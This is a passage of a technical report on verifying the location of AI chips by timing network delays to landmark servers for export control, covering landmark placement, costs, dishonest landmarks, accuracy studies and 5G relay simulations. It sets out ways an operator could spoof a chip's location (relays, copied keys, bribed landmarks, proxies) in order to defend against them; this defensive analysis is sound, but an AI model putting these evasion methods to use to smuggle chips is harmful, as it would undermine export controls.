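Distance hijacking matters because operators have many chips and could leave one at the approved site while moving the rest. If a protocol times a quick exchange and asks for a signature only afterwards, the chip that stayed might supply the quick answers for the others. Cremers and colleagues found hijacking attacks on 10 of the 19 protocols they examined, including some that resist the three older attacks. Their remedy is to tie the prover's identity to the timed answer, which an AI chip can do by authenticating that answer. Rajaraman and colleagues put the time for this at about 10 microseconds with a shared secret key, equivalent to only 1.5 km of distance at the speed of light in a vacuum.

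The classification by Cremers and colleagues, which they call exhaustive, assumes that the landmark is honest and identifies a prover by its key. It therefore excludes captured landmarks. It also excludes chips that don't respond, because they produce no distance measurement. If someone copies a chip's key to a device near the landmark, the definition counts the measured distance as correct, even though the check has failed for export control. *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2011) uses a separate term, impersonation fraud, for one device posing as another.

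Papers also use attack names differently. *Privacy-Preserving and Secure Spectrum Sharing for Database-Driven Cognitive Radio Networks* (2026) uses a compromised device as a relay in its "distance hijacking" test, and the round-trip time still reveals the true distance. A test plan is clearer if it specifies what the attacker controls and what the evaluator will measure.

| Class of attack | Resources the operator needs | Quantity to measure |
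|---|---|---|
| Adding delay | Control of the host or network; knowledge of landmark positions to steer a best guess | Shift in the estimated location; rise in the threshold when delay affects calibration |
| Shortening an unauthenticated measurement | Control of the host or part of the route; for hijacking, a second chip near the landmark | Share of timed replies that the verifier accepts without proof of the right key and a fresh challenge |
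| Relaying genuine replies | Equipment near the landmark and a fast link to the chip | False acceptance rate at each relay distance; hidden relay distance |
| Proxy or VPN | A machine or rented connection in the permitted region | Change in the verifier's decision when only the address changes; delay added by fetching the signed reply |
| Copied key | Physical access to the chip and the means to extract its key | Time, cost and equipment needed for extraction; share of duplicate keys that the verifier detects |
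| False or captured landmark | Control of the chip's network, if the chip holds the clock; otherwise a break-in at a landmark | Share of false landmarks that the chip accepts; location error for each number of captured landmarks |
| Not answering | Control of the power or network | Time from the last valid reply until the verifier reacts or the chip stops computing |

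## Where must the landmark servers stand, and who can be trusted to run them?

At ordinary internet speeds, a landmark can show that an honest chip is outside the forbidden area only if that area is at least three to four times as far from the landmark as the chip is.

Placing landmarks is easy in some countries. São Paulo is about 14,000 km from the nearest part of China, so a single landmark 2,500 km away could clear a data centre there. But central Seoul is only about 40 km from North Korea. A landmark there would have to receive a reply within 0.27 milliseconds and could clear only data centres within about 10 to 13 km, and signing time would reduce that range further. Spreading landmarks evenly over the world would therefore put more than enough in Brazil and too few in South Korea.

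The unsigned outline that builds on the IAPS paper therefore recommends more landmarks near the borders of restricted countries, with especially dense coverage in Taiwan and South Korea. But the border itself is a poor site for a landmark, because even a very fast reply could have come from just across it. If a data centre is 60 km from the border, a landmark beside the data centre can rule out the other side with any reply faster than 0.4 milliseconds.

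Landmarks must also be close to the chips by cable, not only on the map. The outline warns that internet providers in countries with less developed networks may send domestic traffic abroad and back. It advises putting landmarks in data centres that connect directly to the chip users' internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

### A worked layout for southern Malaysia

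*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) lists shipment through Southeast Asia among the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Suppose a verifier wants to check chips in a data centre at Kulai, in southern Malaysia, and has landmarks in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok. The forbidden area is mainland China and Hainan. This example ignores the small islands and reefs that China holds in the South China Sea, some of which are closer. The table assumes an honest reply takes four times as long as light would need, and leaves out signing time.

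| Landmark | Distance to data centre | Distance to nearest part of China | Time limit at vacuum speed | Honest reply | Distance bound from that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 40 km | 1,970 km (Hainan) | 13.1 ms | 1.1 ms | 160 km |
| Kuala Lumpur | 270 km | 1,870 km (Hainan) | 12.5 ms | 7.2 ms | 1,080 km |
| Jakarta | 950 km | 2,720 km (Hainan) | 18.1 ms | 25 ms | 3,800 km |
| Bangkok | 1,390 km | 830 km (Yunnan) | 5.5 ms | 37 ms | 5,560 km |

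The Singapore landmark narrows the chip's location to Singapore, southern Malaysia and some nearby Indonesian territory. The Kuala Lumpur landmark rules out Bangkok, Jakarta and all of China, but the chip could still be in Ho Chi Minh City or Phnom Penh. The Jakarta landmark rules out Beijing and Shanghai, but not Hainan or Hong Kong. With a more direct cable, an honest reply to Jakarta might arrive fast enough to rule out all of China. No cable could do this for Bangkok, because the data centre is farther from Bangkok than China is.

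If the Singapore landmark fails, the verifier can still use Kuala Lumpur to show that the chip is not in China, but can no longer tell whether it is in Malaysia or southern Vietnam. That would matter if the export licence covered only Malaysia. If Kuala Lumpur fails too, the verifier cannot clear the chip even if it is in its declared location. Losing Jakarta or Bangkok makes no difference to the result for this data centre.

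Those two servers should not depend on the same hosting company or cable, or one fault could disable both. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could also try to knock them offline by flooding them with traffic. According to the outline, most such attacks last only hours, so the verifier can repeat the check later. Until then, the chip remains unverified and is not treated as having passed.

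### Global, regional and on-site landmarks

A sparse global network suits data centres far from any forbidden area, where one landmark can serve a whole region. It would also show roughly where a missing chip had gone, but export control doesn't require this. A chip registered in Malaysia and moved to China fails the check in Malaysia even if the verifier has no landmarks elsewhere. The verifier therefore needs landmarks near the places where chips are allowed to be, with the densest clusters where those places are close to a forbidden border. According to AI Frontiers, such a targeted network would be smaller and cheaper than a global one.

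Where the border is very close, the landmark may have to be inside the data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark very close to the chip can make the measurement very precise. If the whole exchange takes 0.1 milliseconds, the chip is within 15 km of the landmark.

An on-site landmark is in the operator's building, so the operator could move the landmark and the chips to another country together, and the chips would still answer just as quickly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests the landmark could itself be a secured chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secret key if anyone tampers with it. This protects the landmark's key and clock but doesn't stop the operator from moving the landmark, so an outside landmark still has to check where it is. If the outside check puts the secured chip within 160 km of Singapore, and the secured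 chip puts an AI chip within 15 km of itself, the AI chip is within 175 km of Singapore. The two checks need to happen at nearly the same time, or the operator could move equipment between them.

Adding the two distances makes the bound slightly looser than it would be with the outside check alone, if the AI chip could have answered the outside landmark just as fast. The practical advantage is that only one device, the secured chip on site, has to communicate with the outside. Data-centre firewalls usually block incoming messages from unknown senders, and O'Gara and colleagues ask how location checks could work in facilities that keep their machines off the internet altogether. But anyone who extracted the secured chip's key could vouch for every chip in the building, or for chips that had left it.

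A landmark in another company's building nearby is a compromise, since the operator doesn't control it but its messages must travel through a few kilometres of cable. For sites near borders, O'Gara and colleagues also suggest routing the messages over satellite links or putting landmarks on the satellites themselves. The signals would avoid winding cables, but the chip's owner would probably have to install an antenna.

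### How many landmarks, and at what cost?

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million. According to Transformer, the annual figure is based on an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. The fivefold range therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about how many servers are needed.

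The earlier IAPS estimate of under $1 million to set up a scheme and run it for several years was for a much smaller network, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes as "several dozen" landmarks. At $25,000 each, 40 servers would use up the $1 million in the first year. For the budget to last three years, each server could cost at most about $8,300 per year, with nothing left for software. The two estimates therefore differ on the price of a landmark as well as the number. IAPS says that working out where to put the landmarks is "not a trivial issue" and leaves the exact plan to later work.

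The most quoted number, fewer than 500 landmarks for good accuracy worldwide, has a weaker basis. AI Frontiers attributes it to previous research. A likely source is a trial of a system called BFT-PoLoc, which used 450 landmarks, all in the United States and neighbouring countries. If so, the number applies to one well-connected region, not the world. For comparison, *GeoFINDR* drew on a public network with about 850 suitable landmarks worldwide.

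Showing that a chip is outside a forbidden area takes fewer landmarks than locating it wherever it is. If the permitted chips were concentrated in 50 data-centre hubs, placing three landmarks near each would require 150 servers, which would cost $3.75 million a year at IAPS's price. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published a map of the hubs and their distances to forbidden areas.

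The price per server may also be too low. IPinfo, which runs a worldwide network of measurement servers, reports in *The Infrastructure Behind Active Measurement* that renting them is the smallest part of the cost, and that most of the investment goes into finding suppliers, negotiating contracts, arranging payments and maintaining the network. IPinfo sells the resulting data, so it has a reason to stress how hard the work is. But its experience matches the technical advice about placement, since it values one server in a poorly covered network more than a dozen in Amazon's cloud regions.

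Even $12.5 million a year would be modest for the US government. It is less than 3% of the $450 million that, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the administration has requested for 2027 for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timing-based location checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results.

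### When some landmarks lie

A landmark that reports false times can do more harm than one that fails, because it can make the result wrong rather than just less precise. For example, an operator who has moved a chip from Kulai to China could bribe or hack whoever runs the Singapore landmark. The landmark could then report a reply time of 1 millisecond, which would place the chip within a disc around Singapore that excludes its true location.

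Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, designed a protocol for this problem while working at Witness Chain, a blockchain company. Its participants do not trust one another, and some of the landmarks may lie about their own positions or their measurements. The protocol works as follows:

1. Each landmark exchanges messages with other machines at stated positions and draws a curve that gives the greatest distance it has seen for each delay. If those machines may be lying, it discards the points with the most distance for their delay, because a false position far away would distort the curve most.
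2. When a device claims a location, the landmarks within 2,000 km of the claimed point each time 20 exchanges with it. Both sides sign their messages, which rules out early answers.
3. Each landmark converts its shortest time into a maximum distance using its curve.
4. For every compass direction from the claimed point, the protocol works out how far away the device could be according to each landmark. It discards the smallest answers, as many as there may be dishonest landmarks, and keeps the smallest one left.
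5. The largest distance that remains in any direction is the uncertainty, meaning the farthest the device could be from where it claims to be.

Step 4 uses a short piece of trigonometry. Let m be the maximum distance from a landmark to the device, c the distance from the landmark to the claimed point, and α the angle between the chosen direction and the direction pointing straight away from the landmark. The device can then be at most

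R = √(m² − c² sin² α) − c cos α

from the claimed point in that direction. If the landmark is 300 km from the claimed point and the maximum distance is 500 km, the device could be 200 km beyond the claimed point, or 800 km from it in the direction that leads back past the landmark.

A landmark helping someone cheat has to make the distance look too short, so the protocol discards the shortest distances. On a map, each landmark's distance is the radius of a disc around it. If up to three of ten landmarks may lie, the result is the area inside at least seven of the ten discs. Sheng and colleagues prove that this area always includes the device's true location, because every honest landmark's disc contains it. The proof assumes that an honest landmark's curve never underestimates the distance, which an unusually fast private link could violate.

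If up to k landmarks may be dishonest, the landmarks must be placed so that at least k + 1 of them rule out any location the verifier needs to dismiss. In the Kulai layout, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur both rule out all of China, but neither Jakarta nor Bangkok rules out Hainan. The verifier can therefore tolerate one dishonest landmark but not two.

In the trial, the researchers tried to distinguish devices in the United States from devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba that falsely claimed to be in the United States. They rejected any claim with an uncertainty above 1,000 km, which caught all 206 false claims. With 450 honest landmarks, the rule also rejected 5% of the true claims. That false rejection rate rose to 15% with 37 landmarks and 20% with 22. These measurements used ordinary pings because the devices could not run the signing software.

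Sheng and colleagues tested the protocol with 2%, 5% and 10% of landmarks dishonest, and conclude that it withstands only up to 2%, with a 12% error rate in classifying claims. The abstract reports above 95% accuracy as long as most landmarks are honest, but that figure applies only to the curves in step 1. The paper's protocol discards the smallest uncertainties, but its account of this test describes discarding the highest, which would not stop a landmark from making a device look too close. The test needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the 2% figure.

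The researchers found they could tolerate more dishonesty, perhaps up to 10%, by ignoring a 60-degree sector around the direction of greatest uncertainty. That may be acceptable for a blockchain whose computers are meant to be spread around the world. For export control, ignoring a sector that pointed towards China would be a serious mistake.

The protocol also assumes that dishonest landmarks are scattered at random, but a smuggler would concentrate on corrupting the few landmarks near one data centre. Nine landmarks are 2% of a network of 450, but 30% of the 30 that might take part in a particular check. The verifier should therefore decide how many dishonest landmarks to tolerate for each site rather than for the whole network.

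Comparing landmarks with one another also catches honest mistakes. Alpay and Alpay looked for the location that agreed with the most measurements, which let them discard the one probe whose registered position was wrong. The outline suggests making deliberate fraud harder by running the measurement software in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove what code they are running. An enclave would not reveal that someone had moved the server, so the server's position needs a separate check.

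### Proving a landmark's identity to the chip

Landmarks need to authenticate themselves mainly in designs where the chip does the timing. The outline proposes that the chip and the landmark each prove their identity with a signed certificate before the timing starts. Semiconductor Engineering describes a security processor on the chip that measures its distance from trusted, authenticated servers each time the chip starts up.

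A certificate proves a landmark's identity but not its location. An operator who steals the landmark's key can answer from a machine beside the chip and make the chip appear close to the real landmark. The chip therefore needs a way to learn that a certificate is no longer valid, and the certificate issuer must also be trustworthy.

### Who should run the network?

The chip designer is technically the simplest choice of operator, because it already controls the firmware and the chips' identity keys. Nvidia has built such a system. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) describes an optional software update that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company's Fleet Intelligence tracking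 tool covers 100,000 chips.

A chip designer that ran the landmarks would be checking its own customers, and could lose sales by reporting a diversion. To avoid such conflicts of interest, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run both the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. Separately, CSET wants a single body to be responsible for reporting a misplaced chip, even when the chip changes hands, and says this body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

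No such certification exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald say that accrediting outside auditors could make up for BIS's limited resources, but that BIS would first have to set up a system for doing so. A third party could also be a separate company and still not be independent. If chip designers chose and paid it, it would have a reason to keep them happy. If it rented its landmarks from a cloud company that also operated the chips under test, that company would control both ends of the measurement. A landmark network could instead spread its servers across many providers. IPinfo used 46 infrastructure providers for the servers it added in the second quarter of 2026, and says that no single provider accounts for a meaningful share of its network.

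BIS would have the most control if it ran the landmarks itself, but foreign buyers might object to depending on American government servers. The objection is stronger if chips stop working when they cannot confirm their location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that whoever controls the landmarks could then shut down a particular chip by refusing to answer it. Chips could hide their identity when they contact a landmark, but the landmark could refuse anonymous requests.

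The same paper suggests letting chips trust landmarks run by several states. If one state's confirmation is enough, a single dishonest state can vouch for a smuggled chip, but if every state has to confirm, a single state can disable a chip by staying silent. Requiring confirmation from any two of three states would protect against one state doing either, provided each state's landmarks were close enough to the data centre to rule out the forbidden area on their own.

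## How accurately can network delays locate an honestly operated chip?

With a landmark in the same metropolitan area, delay measurements usually locate an honest machine to within a few tens of kilometres. Without one, errors of several hundred kilometres are common. Nearly all of the evidence comes from ordinary servers. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip but give no accuracy for it. In 2026, Alpay and Alpay drew overlapping discs for rented cloud chips, which rule out some locations but don't show how large the error is.

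### What slows a signal down

Cables go around obstacles, and networks exchange traffic only at certain meeting points, which can be far from the direct route. Many of the links between Middle Eastern networks, for example, are in Europe (Du, Candela and colleagues, 2020, *RIPE IPmap Active Geolocation*). Dubai and Riyadh are about 870 km apart, so a round trip through straight fibre would take just under 9 milliseconds. A round trip via Frankfurt would take about 90 milliseconds.

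Every router takes a little time to read a message and pass it on, and a message that meets other traffic waits in a queue. The host computer also takes time to hand the challenge to the chip and send back the reply. At the fibre speed, each millisecond of round-trip time that the verifier mistakes for travel adds 100 km to the estimated distance. Kohls and Diaz (2021) point out in *VerLoc* that a constant computing time does little harm, because the verifier can allow for it, but that computing time that varies from machine to machine makes locations less accurate.

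The outward and return delays can also differ. In *CPV*, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot timed each direction separately between 80 pairs of servers in the United States and Canada in April 2013. For one pair about 950 km apart, the typical delay was 30 milliseconds one way and 16 the other. In 13% of the pairs, the slower direction took more than twice as long as the faster one.

Together, these effects mean that a single delay can correspond to a wide range of distances. Kohls and Diaz cite effective internet speeds between 22% and 67% of the speed of light in a vacuum. At those speeds, a 10-millisecond round trip can correspond to any distance from about 330 to 1,000 km.

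Repeating the measurement and using the shortest round trip removes some of the uncertainty, because queues and busy computers affect that trip least. If one round trip in ten meets no queue and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts meets no queue is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 88% for 20 attempts and 99.5% for 50. In practice a queue can last for hours and affect many attempts in a row, so Du and colleagues recommend spreading the measurements over a longer period.

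The shortest round-trip times between well-connected servers are quite stable. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the shortest times between 780 servers in each hour of one day and found a correlation of at least 99.5% between any two hours. But taking more samples doesn't remove the delay from a detour, because every message takes the same detour.

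### Turning delays into a position

To make a best guess at the chip's position, a verifier usually starts with a curve that converts each delay into a likely distance. Kohls and Diaz fitted theirs to 1.8 million measurements between 16 servers and 6,042 relays of the anonymity network Tor. Their curve gives the most probable distance for a delay, whereas the curves in BFT-PoLoc give the greatest distance.

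The next step is to find the point on the map that best fits all the distances at once. Let g(tᵢ) be the distance that the curve gives for the round-trip time to landmark i, and let d(L, i) be the actual distance from a candidate location L to that landmark. The mismatch at that landmark is

Δᵢ = |d(L, i) − g(tᵢ)|

and the best guess is the location L that makes

√( Σ (wᵢ Δᵢ)² ÷ n )

as small as possible, where n is the number of landmarks and the weights wᵢ allow for the fact that some distances are noisier than others. VerLoc finds this location by gradient descent. It starts from a rough guess, moves the guess in whichever direction reduces the mismatch fastest, and stops when no further move helps.

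A set of probabilities is more useful than a single point for deciding which country a chip is in. VerLoc therefore also draws a disc around each landmark, using the fibre speed to convert the measured delay into a radius, and lays a grid over the area where the discs overlap. It scores each grid point by how well it fits the delays, adds up the scores in each country and picks the country with the highest total.

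Both methods work best with landmarks on all sides, because extra delay from opposite directions tends to cancel out. If most landmarks are on one side, the extra delay pushes the estimate away from them. In simulations by Kohls and Diaz, 95% of the failures for machines in Spain, at the corner of Europe, coincided with a one-sided set of landmarks, compared with 20% for machines in Romania, which is more central.

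### VerLoc on a live network

In 2021 Kohls and Diaz tested a prototype of VerLoc on Nym, a network of independently run servers that hides who is communicating with whom. After they removed servers with old software or unreadable locations, 3,460 remained, and they evaluated 943 of these in Europe. Each server pinged every other server 200 times and kept the shortest time. Kohls and Diaz then located each server using 80 randomly chosen others as landmarks.

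The field results had a median error of 60 km and a mean of 178 km. Using 40 landmarks instead of 80 changed the median by less than half a kilometre. An earlier simulation of 1,000 European servers had a higher median error, 103 km, but a lower mean, 122 km, and identified the correct country 92% of the time.

VerLoc also gives each location estimate a confidence score, the share of a server's measurements that imply a plausible signal speed. About two thirds of the Nym servers scored above the threshold, with a median error of 55 km. The median error for the rest was 256 km. The score helps identify weak estimates, but a verifier that required a score above the threshold would have had no usable location for about a third of the servers, even though Kohls and Diaz expected no deliberate manipulation in that network.

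Some of the largest errors measured for VerLoc may come from wrong reference locations. Each server's "true" location was the centre of the town its operator had entered. Kohls and Diaz compared 1,395 of these entries with an IP address database and found a different country in 9% of cases. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) describes the same problem in RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network that many location studies rely on. Positions there can be wrong by thousands of kilometres, and errors can last for months.

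### Checking a claim with three landmarks

Client Presence Verification (CPV), the system that Abdou and colleagues tested in 2013, does not estimate a position. It asks only whether a machine is inside a triangle formed by three landmarks around the claimed location:

1. Each landmark sends the machine a signed timestamp, which the machine must forward at once to the other two. This gives the delay from A through the machine to B, from B through the machine to A, and so on for each pair.
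2. For each pair of landmarks, CPV keeps the faster of the two directions. If the results are 20 milliseconds for A and B, 24 for A and C, and 28 for B and C, the one-way delays to the machine are 8, 12 and 16 milliseconds.
3. CPV treats these delays, and the delays between the landmarks themselves, as the lengths of lines. The machine and each pair of landmarks form a small triangle. If the machine is inside the large triangle, the three small ones fill it exactly. If it is outside, their areas add up to more.
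4. CPV allows a small tolerance, repeats the test up to 600 times, and accepts the claim if a large enough share of the tests succeed.

Since CPV compares delays only with other delays in the same region, it doesn't need a curve, and congestion that slows the whole region has less effect.

Abdou and colleagues used 80 machines on PlanetLab, a research network, to form 34 triangles, the smallest about the size of Maryland and the largest about the size of Spain. They made 146 checks on machines inside a triangle and 2,301 on machines outside. When they left out the inside machines closest to an edge, the false acceptance rate was 1% and the false rejection rate was 2%. With those machines included, false acceptance rose to 7–9% and false rejection to 12–13%. CPV rejected 97% of the false claims made from more than 200 km away.

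These rates are probably optimistic for new machines, because Abdou and colleagues chose the tolerance and pass mark for each triangle using the same machines on which they then measured the errors. The edge problem would also arise in practice. Kulai, the site in southern Malaysia, is only about 10 to 15 km from the straight line between Kuala Lumpur and Singapore, so it would be an edge case in any triangle with those two cities as corners.

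### How much a nearby landmark helps

Du and colleagues evaluated a simpler method that RIPE, the European internet registry, offers to the public. The method finds the RIPE Atlas device with the fastest reply, lists the cities near that device, and picks one based on its distance, population and number of network facilities. The test machines included servers in data centres. For the 870 addresses the method could locate, the median error was 6 km. Three quarters of the estimates were within 26 km of the true location, and 95% were within 344 km.

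The largest errors occurred mainly when no device was close by. When the fastest reply took no more than about 2 milliseconds, at least 95% of the errors were below 40 km. But in a separate set of internet routers, only about a quarter had a device that close.

A best guess can be wrong even when the distance bound is right. In one case, the fastest reply from a router in Budapest went to a device in Vienna and took 7.86 milliseconds. At the fibre speed, this correctly places the router within 786 km of Vienna. But the method searched only the 100 cities nearest to the device, which did not include Budapest. It selected Vienna, the largest city on the list, and so put the router in the wrong country.

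Other work also favours landmarks close to the target. *Locating and Enumerating Anycast* (2026) adopts the settings of an earlier test that used routers with similar delays as extra reference points and, according to the paper, had a median error of 10.1 km. Cho and colleagues conclude from earlier research that one-way delays above 30 milliseconds mostly reflect factors other than distance. Good networks do not make up for distant landmarks. In *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010), a delay-based system called Spotter gave results consistent to within 40 km for about 78% of addresses in Europe but only 44% in the United States, where most of its landmarks were on the coasts.

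In *Replication*, Darwich, Rimlinger and colleagues (2023) repeated a method that had reportedly located machines much more accurately, to the right street, but they could not reach that accuracy.

### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

The evidence is weakest for the regions that matter most for diversion. The Nym results cover Europe, and the CPV results cover North America. Of the 780 landmarks that Cho and colleagues used, 438 were in Europe and only 122 in Asia. Du and colleagues placed 98% of their Asian addresses within 40 km, compared with 73% in Europe, but most of the Asian addresses were in a few well-connected cities. Their result is encouraging for a data centre in Singapore but is little evidence of how accurately one in a smaller town could be located.

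Newer studies address different questions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses more than 1,300 IPinfo servers in 170 countries to check whether the advertised locations of certain public servers are consistent with their network delays. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026) evaluates the locations listed in IP address databases, not delays. It finds errors above 100 km in 53–61% of Asian cases, compared with 9–20% in Europe, although most of the wrong locations in Asia are still in the right country.

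O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how accurately network delays can locate chips in and around export-controlled countries. A chip vendor could largely answer it by measuring delays to honestly operated chips at a few dozen known sites in each region.

### Why a median error can mislead

The median error of 60 km in the Nym test means that half of the machines were located to within 60 km, but it puts no limit on the error for the other half. The mean error was 178 km, and the better half averaged at most 60 km, so the worse half must have averaged at least 296 km. In the test by Du and colleagues, one address in twenty was off by more than 344 km, 57 times that test's median error.

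Errors also come in clusters, because chips in the same building share a network connection. Suppose a vendor checks 10,000 chips spread evenly over 20 data centres, with the error rates that Du and colleagues found. The checks would probably give badly wrong locations for all 500 chips at one data centre, rather than for 500 chips scattered among the sites. An official might take the 500 matching results as strong evidence of smuggling, even though they all come from the same bad route.

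### How much accuracy does a country-level question need?

A verifier that relies on a best guess of a chip's location may reject an honest chip whenever the error is larger than the distance from the chip's site to the forbidden area. False rejections will stay below 5% if 95% of errors are smaller than that distance, but the median error alone is not enough to establish that they are.

Ruling out a country is easy when the chip is far from its border. Kulai is more than 1,900 km from China, so even an error of 1,000 km would not place an honestly operated chip there in China. Dubai is about 2,250 km from China but only about 150 km from Iran, which is under a US embargo. For a chip in Dubai, a method accurate enough to rule out China could therefore fail to rule out Iran.

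To distinguish a chip in central Seoul from one in North Korea, nearly all errors would have to be smaller than the 40 km to the border. The results from Du and colleagues suggest that a landmark that receives a reply within 2 milliseconds could just about achieve this for honest machines. But at the speed of light in a vacuum, a 2-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 300 km of the landmark, an area that includes much of North Korea. The rest of the apparent accuracy comes from assumptions about where machines usually are.

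Those assumptions can fail even when the location error is small. If a data centre were in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, across the strait from Singapore, a method that favours big cities would probably place it in Singapore. The estimate would be only about 25 km off, but in the wrong country.

### Why honest accuracy says little about spoofing

The network causes the errors in an honest test, whereas an operator attacking the test chooses them. According to Abdou and van Oorschot, such an operator can steer the calculated position to within a few tens of kilometres of a target, which is about as precise as many honest estimates.

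The 97% rejection rate in the CPV experiment applies only to outside machines that reported a false location without tampering with their timing. Abdou and colleagues proved, for idealised distances on a flat map, that adding delay cannot make an outside machine appear to be inside the triangle. They did not test an operator with a fast private link.

Kohls and Diaz also simulated malicious servers that worked together, delayed their replies and reported false times. When 50 of 1,000 servers were malicious, between a third and a half of their false claims succeeded. Once VerLoc rejected servers with low confidence scores, no false claims succeeded until malicious servers made up 30% of the network, and at that level three succeeded.

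This protection also led to errors with honest servers. With 20% of the network malicious, VerLoc accepted and correctly placed 627 of the 800 honest servers, rejected 23, and apparently placed about 150 others in the wrong country. The simulated attackers had no faster links than anyone else, so the results show how many lying participants VerLoc can tolerate, but not how far away an operator with leased fibre could hide a chip.

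## How long a relay can hide within normal variation in delay?

Honest replies from the same chip vary in delay. To accept nearly all of them, a verifier has to set its threshold above the delay of the fastest reply, and an operator can use the gap between the two to hide the delay a relay adds.

Let T be the threshold and t₀ the fastest honest round trip at the approved site. Suppose the operator moves the chip away and connects it to the site with d kilometres of fibre. The signal has to cover that distance twice, so the fastest relayed reply takes

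t₀ + 2d/v

where v is the speed of light in fibre. The verifier accepts the reply if this is no more than T. The longest relay that can pass is the hidden relay distance:

d = v × (T − t₀) ÷ 2

Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and a relayed signal must cover the extra distance both ways. Each millisecond of slack between the fastest honest reply (t₀) and the threshold (T) therefore lets the operator hide about 100 km of relay. If t₀ is 5 milliseconds and T is 8, the operator can hide a relay of about 300 km.

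How much slack a verifier can allow depends on the site. Kulai, in southern Malaysia, is more than 1,900 km from China, so 19 milliseconds of slack would not be enough to hide a fibre relay between them. The limit is 1.5 milliseconds for Dubai, which is about 150 km from Iran, and 0.4 milliseconds for central Seoul, which is 40 km from North Korea.

Unlike the distance bound, the hidden relay distance is an estimate rather than a proven limit, because it assumes that the operator cannot make any other part of the exchange faster than it was in the fastest honest measurement. In the example above, an operator who cut 1 ms from the other 5 ms, perhaps by overclocking the chip, could make the relay 100 km longer. Even without that cut, a link that carried signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum would raise the hidden relay distance from 300 km to almost 450 km.

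### The 5G CATS simulation

Rajaraman and colleagues designed 5G CATS to keep this slack small. The chip package contains its own 5G radio and cryptographic engine, so the timed messages never pass through the operator's host computer, whose drivers and network card would add variable delay. The landmark is the base station at the approved site.

The simulations covered two ways of running the 5G cell. "Default 5G" is the service that most public networks run, designed to carry large amounts of data. The 5G CATS profile approximates a low-latency service intended for uses such as remote surgery and automated controls. Each profile had 20 simulated cells, with 1,000 checks per cell. A check is one challenge and one reply. The threshold was the 99.9th percentile of delay for honest replies, so 999 of every 1,000 would pass.

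| | Default 5G | 5G CATS profile |
|---|---|---|
| Time between opportunities for the chip to transmit | 10 ms | 1.25 ms |
| Fastest honest round trip | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Median honest round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Acceptance threshold | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Spread (threshold minus fastest) | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hidden relay distance from the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length from which every reply was late | 2,000 km | 300 km |

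The default 5G spread depends heavily on the two fastest of 20,000 replies. Measured from the first percentile instead, the spread is 29.15 milliseconds for the default profile and 2.51 milliseconds for the low-latency profile, so the low-latency spread is still more than ten times narrower.

Rajaraman and colleagues then added relays of up to 2,500 km. On the 5G CATS profile, the verifier rejected 1% of replies with a 50 km relay, 27% at 150 km, 99% at 250 km and all at 300 km or more. The 99% rejection rate at 250 km is consistent with the formula's hidden relay distance of 260 km, because the formula describes the operator's best case. A relay close to that length would pass an occasional check but fail nearly all others.

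### What a tighter threshold costs

The same results show how a tighter threshold would affect honest chips. A 50 km relay adds 0.5 milliseconds to each reply and makes about 1% of them late. About 1% of honest replies must therefore come within 0.5 milliseconds of the threshold or exceed it, and a threshold 0.5 milliseconds lower would reject them. Applying this reasoning to the other relay lengths gives the trade-off for the 5G CATS profile:

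| Acceptance threshold | Honest replies rejected | Hidden relay distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5.72 ms | 0.1% | 260 km |
| 5.22 ms | 1% | 210 km |
| 4.22 ms | 27% | 110 km |
| 3.22 ms | 99% | 10 km |

A verifier that judges each reply separately would have to reject more than a quarter of honest replies to bring the longest relay that could go undetected down to 110 km.

Loosening the threshold until every honest reply passes would also let relays through. *Measurement-Driven O-RAN Diagnostics with Tail Latency and Scheduler Indicators* (2026) reports that one type of 5G modem occasionally stalled for several seconds, although most of its replies were fast and a smartphone on the same network showed little variation. A threshold loose enough to cover a 2-second stall would hide 200,000 km of fibre, five times the circumference of the Earth.

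### Why default 5G absorbs a relay of 1,000 km

On default 5G, a 1,000 km relay made only 0.4% of replies late, although the fibre alone adds 10 milliseconds. Rajaraman and colleagues attribute this to the way a 5G device transmits. The base station decides when each device may send, so the device has to wait for a sending slot, request permission and wait for the grant before it can send the chip's reply. In the default cell, sending slots come once every 10 milliseconds, and the chip's side of the exchange takes 35.92 of the 40.25 milliseconds in the median round trip.

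Suppose a reply is ready 8 milliseconds before the next slot. A 500 km relay delays it by 5 milliseconds, but it still goes out in that slot, so the verifier measures the same round trip. In the simulation, a 750 km relay added less than 1 millisecond to the median round trip, and a 1,000 km relay added 5.6 milliseconds. The verifier rejected 51% of replies at 1,500 km and all of them at 2,000 km or more.

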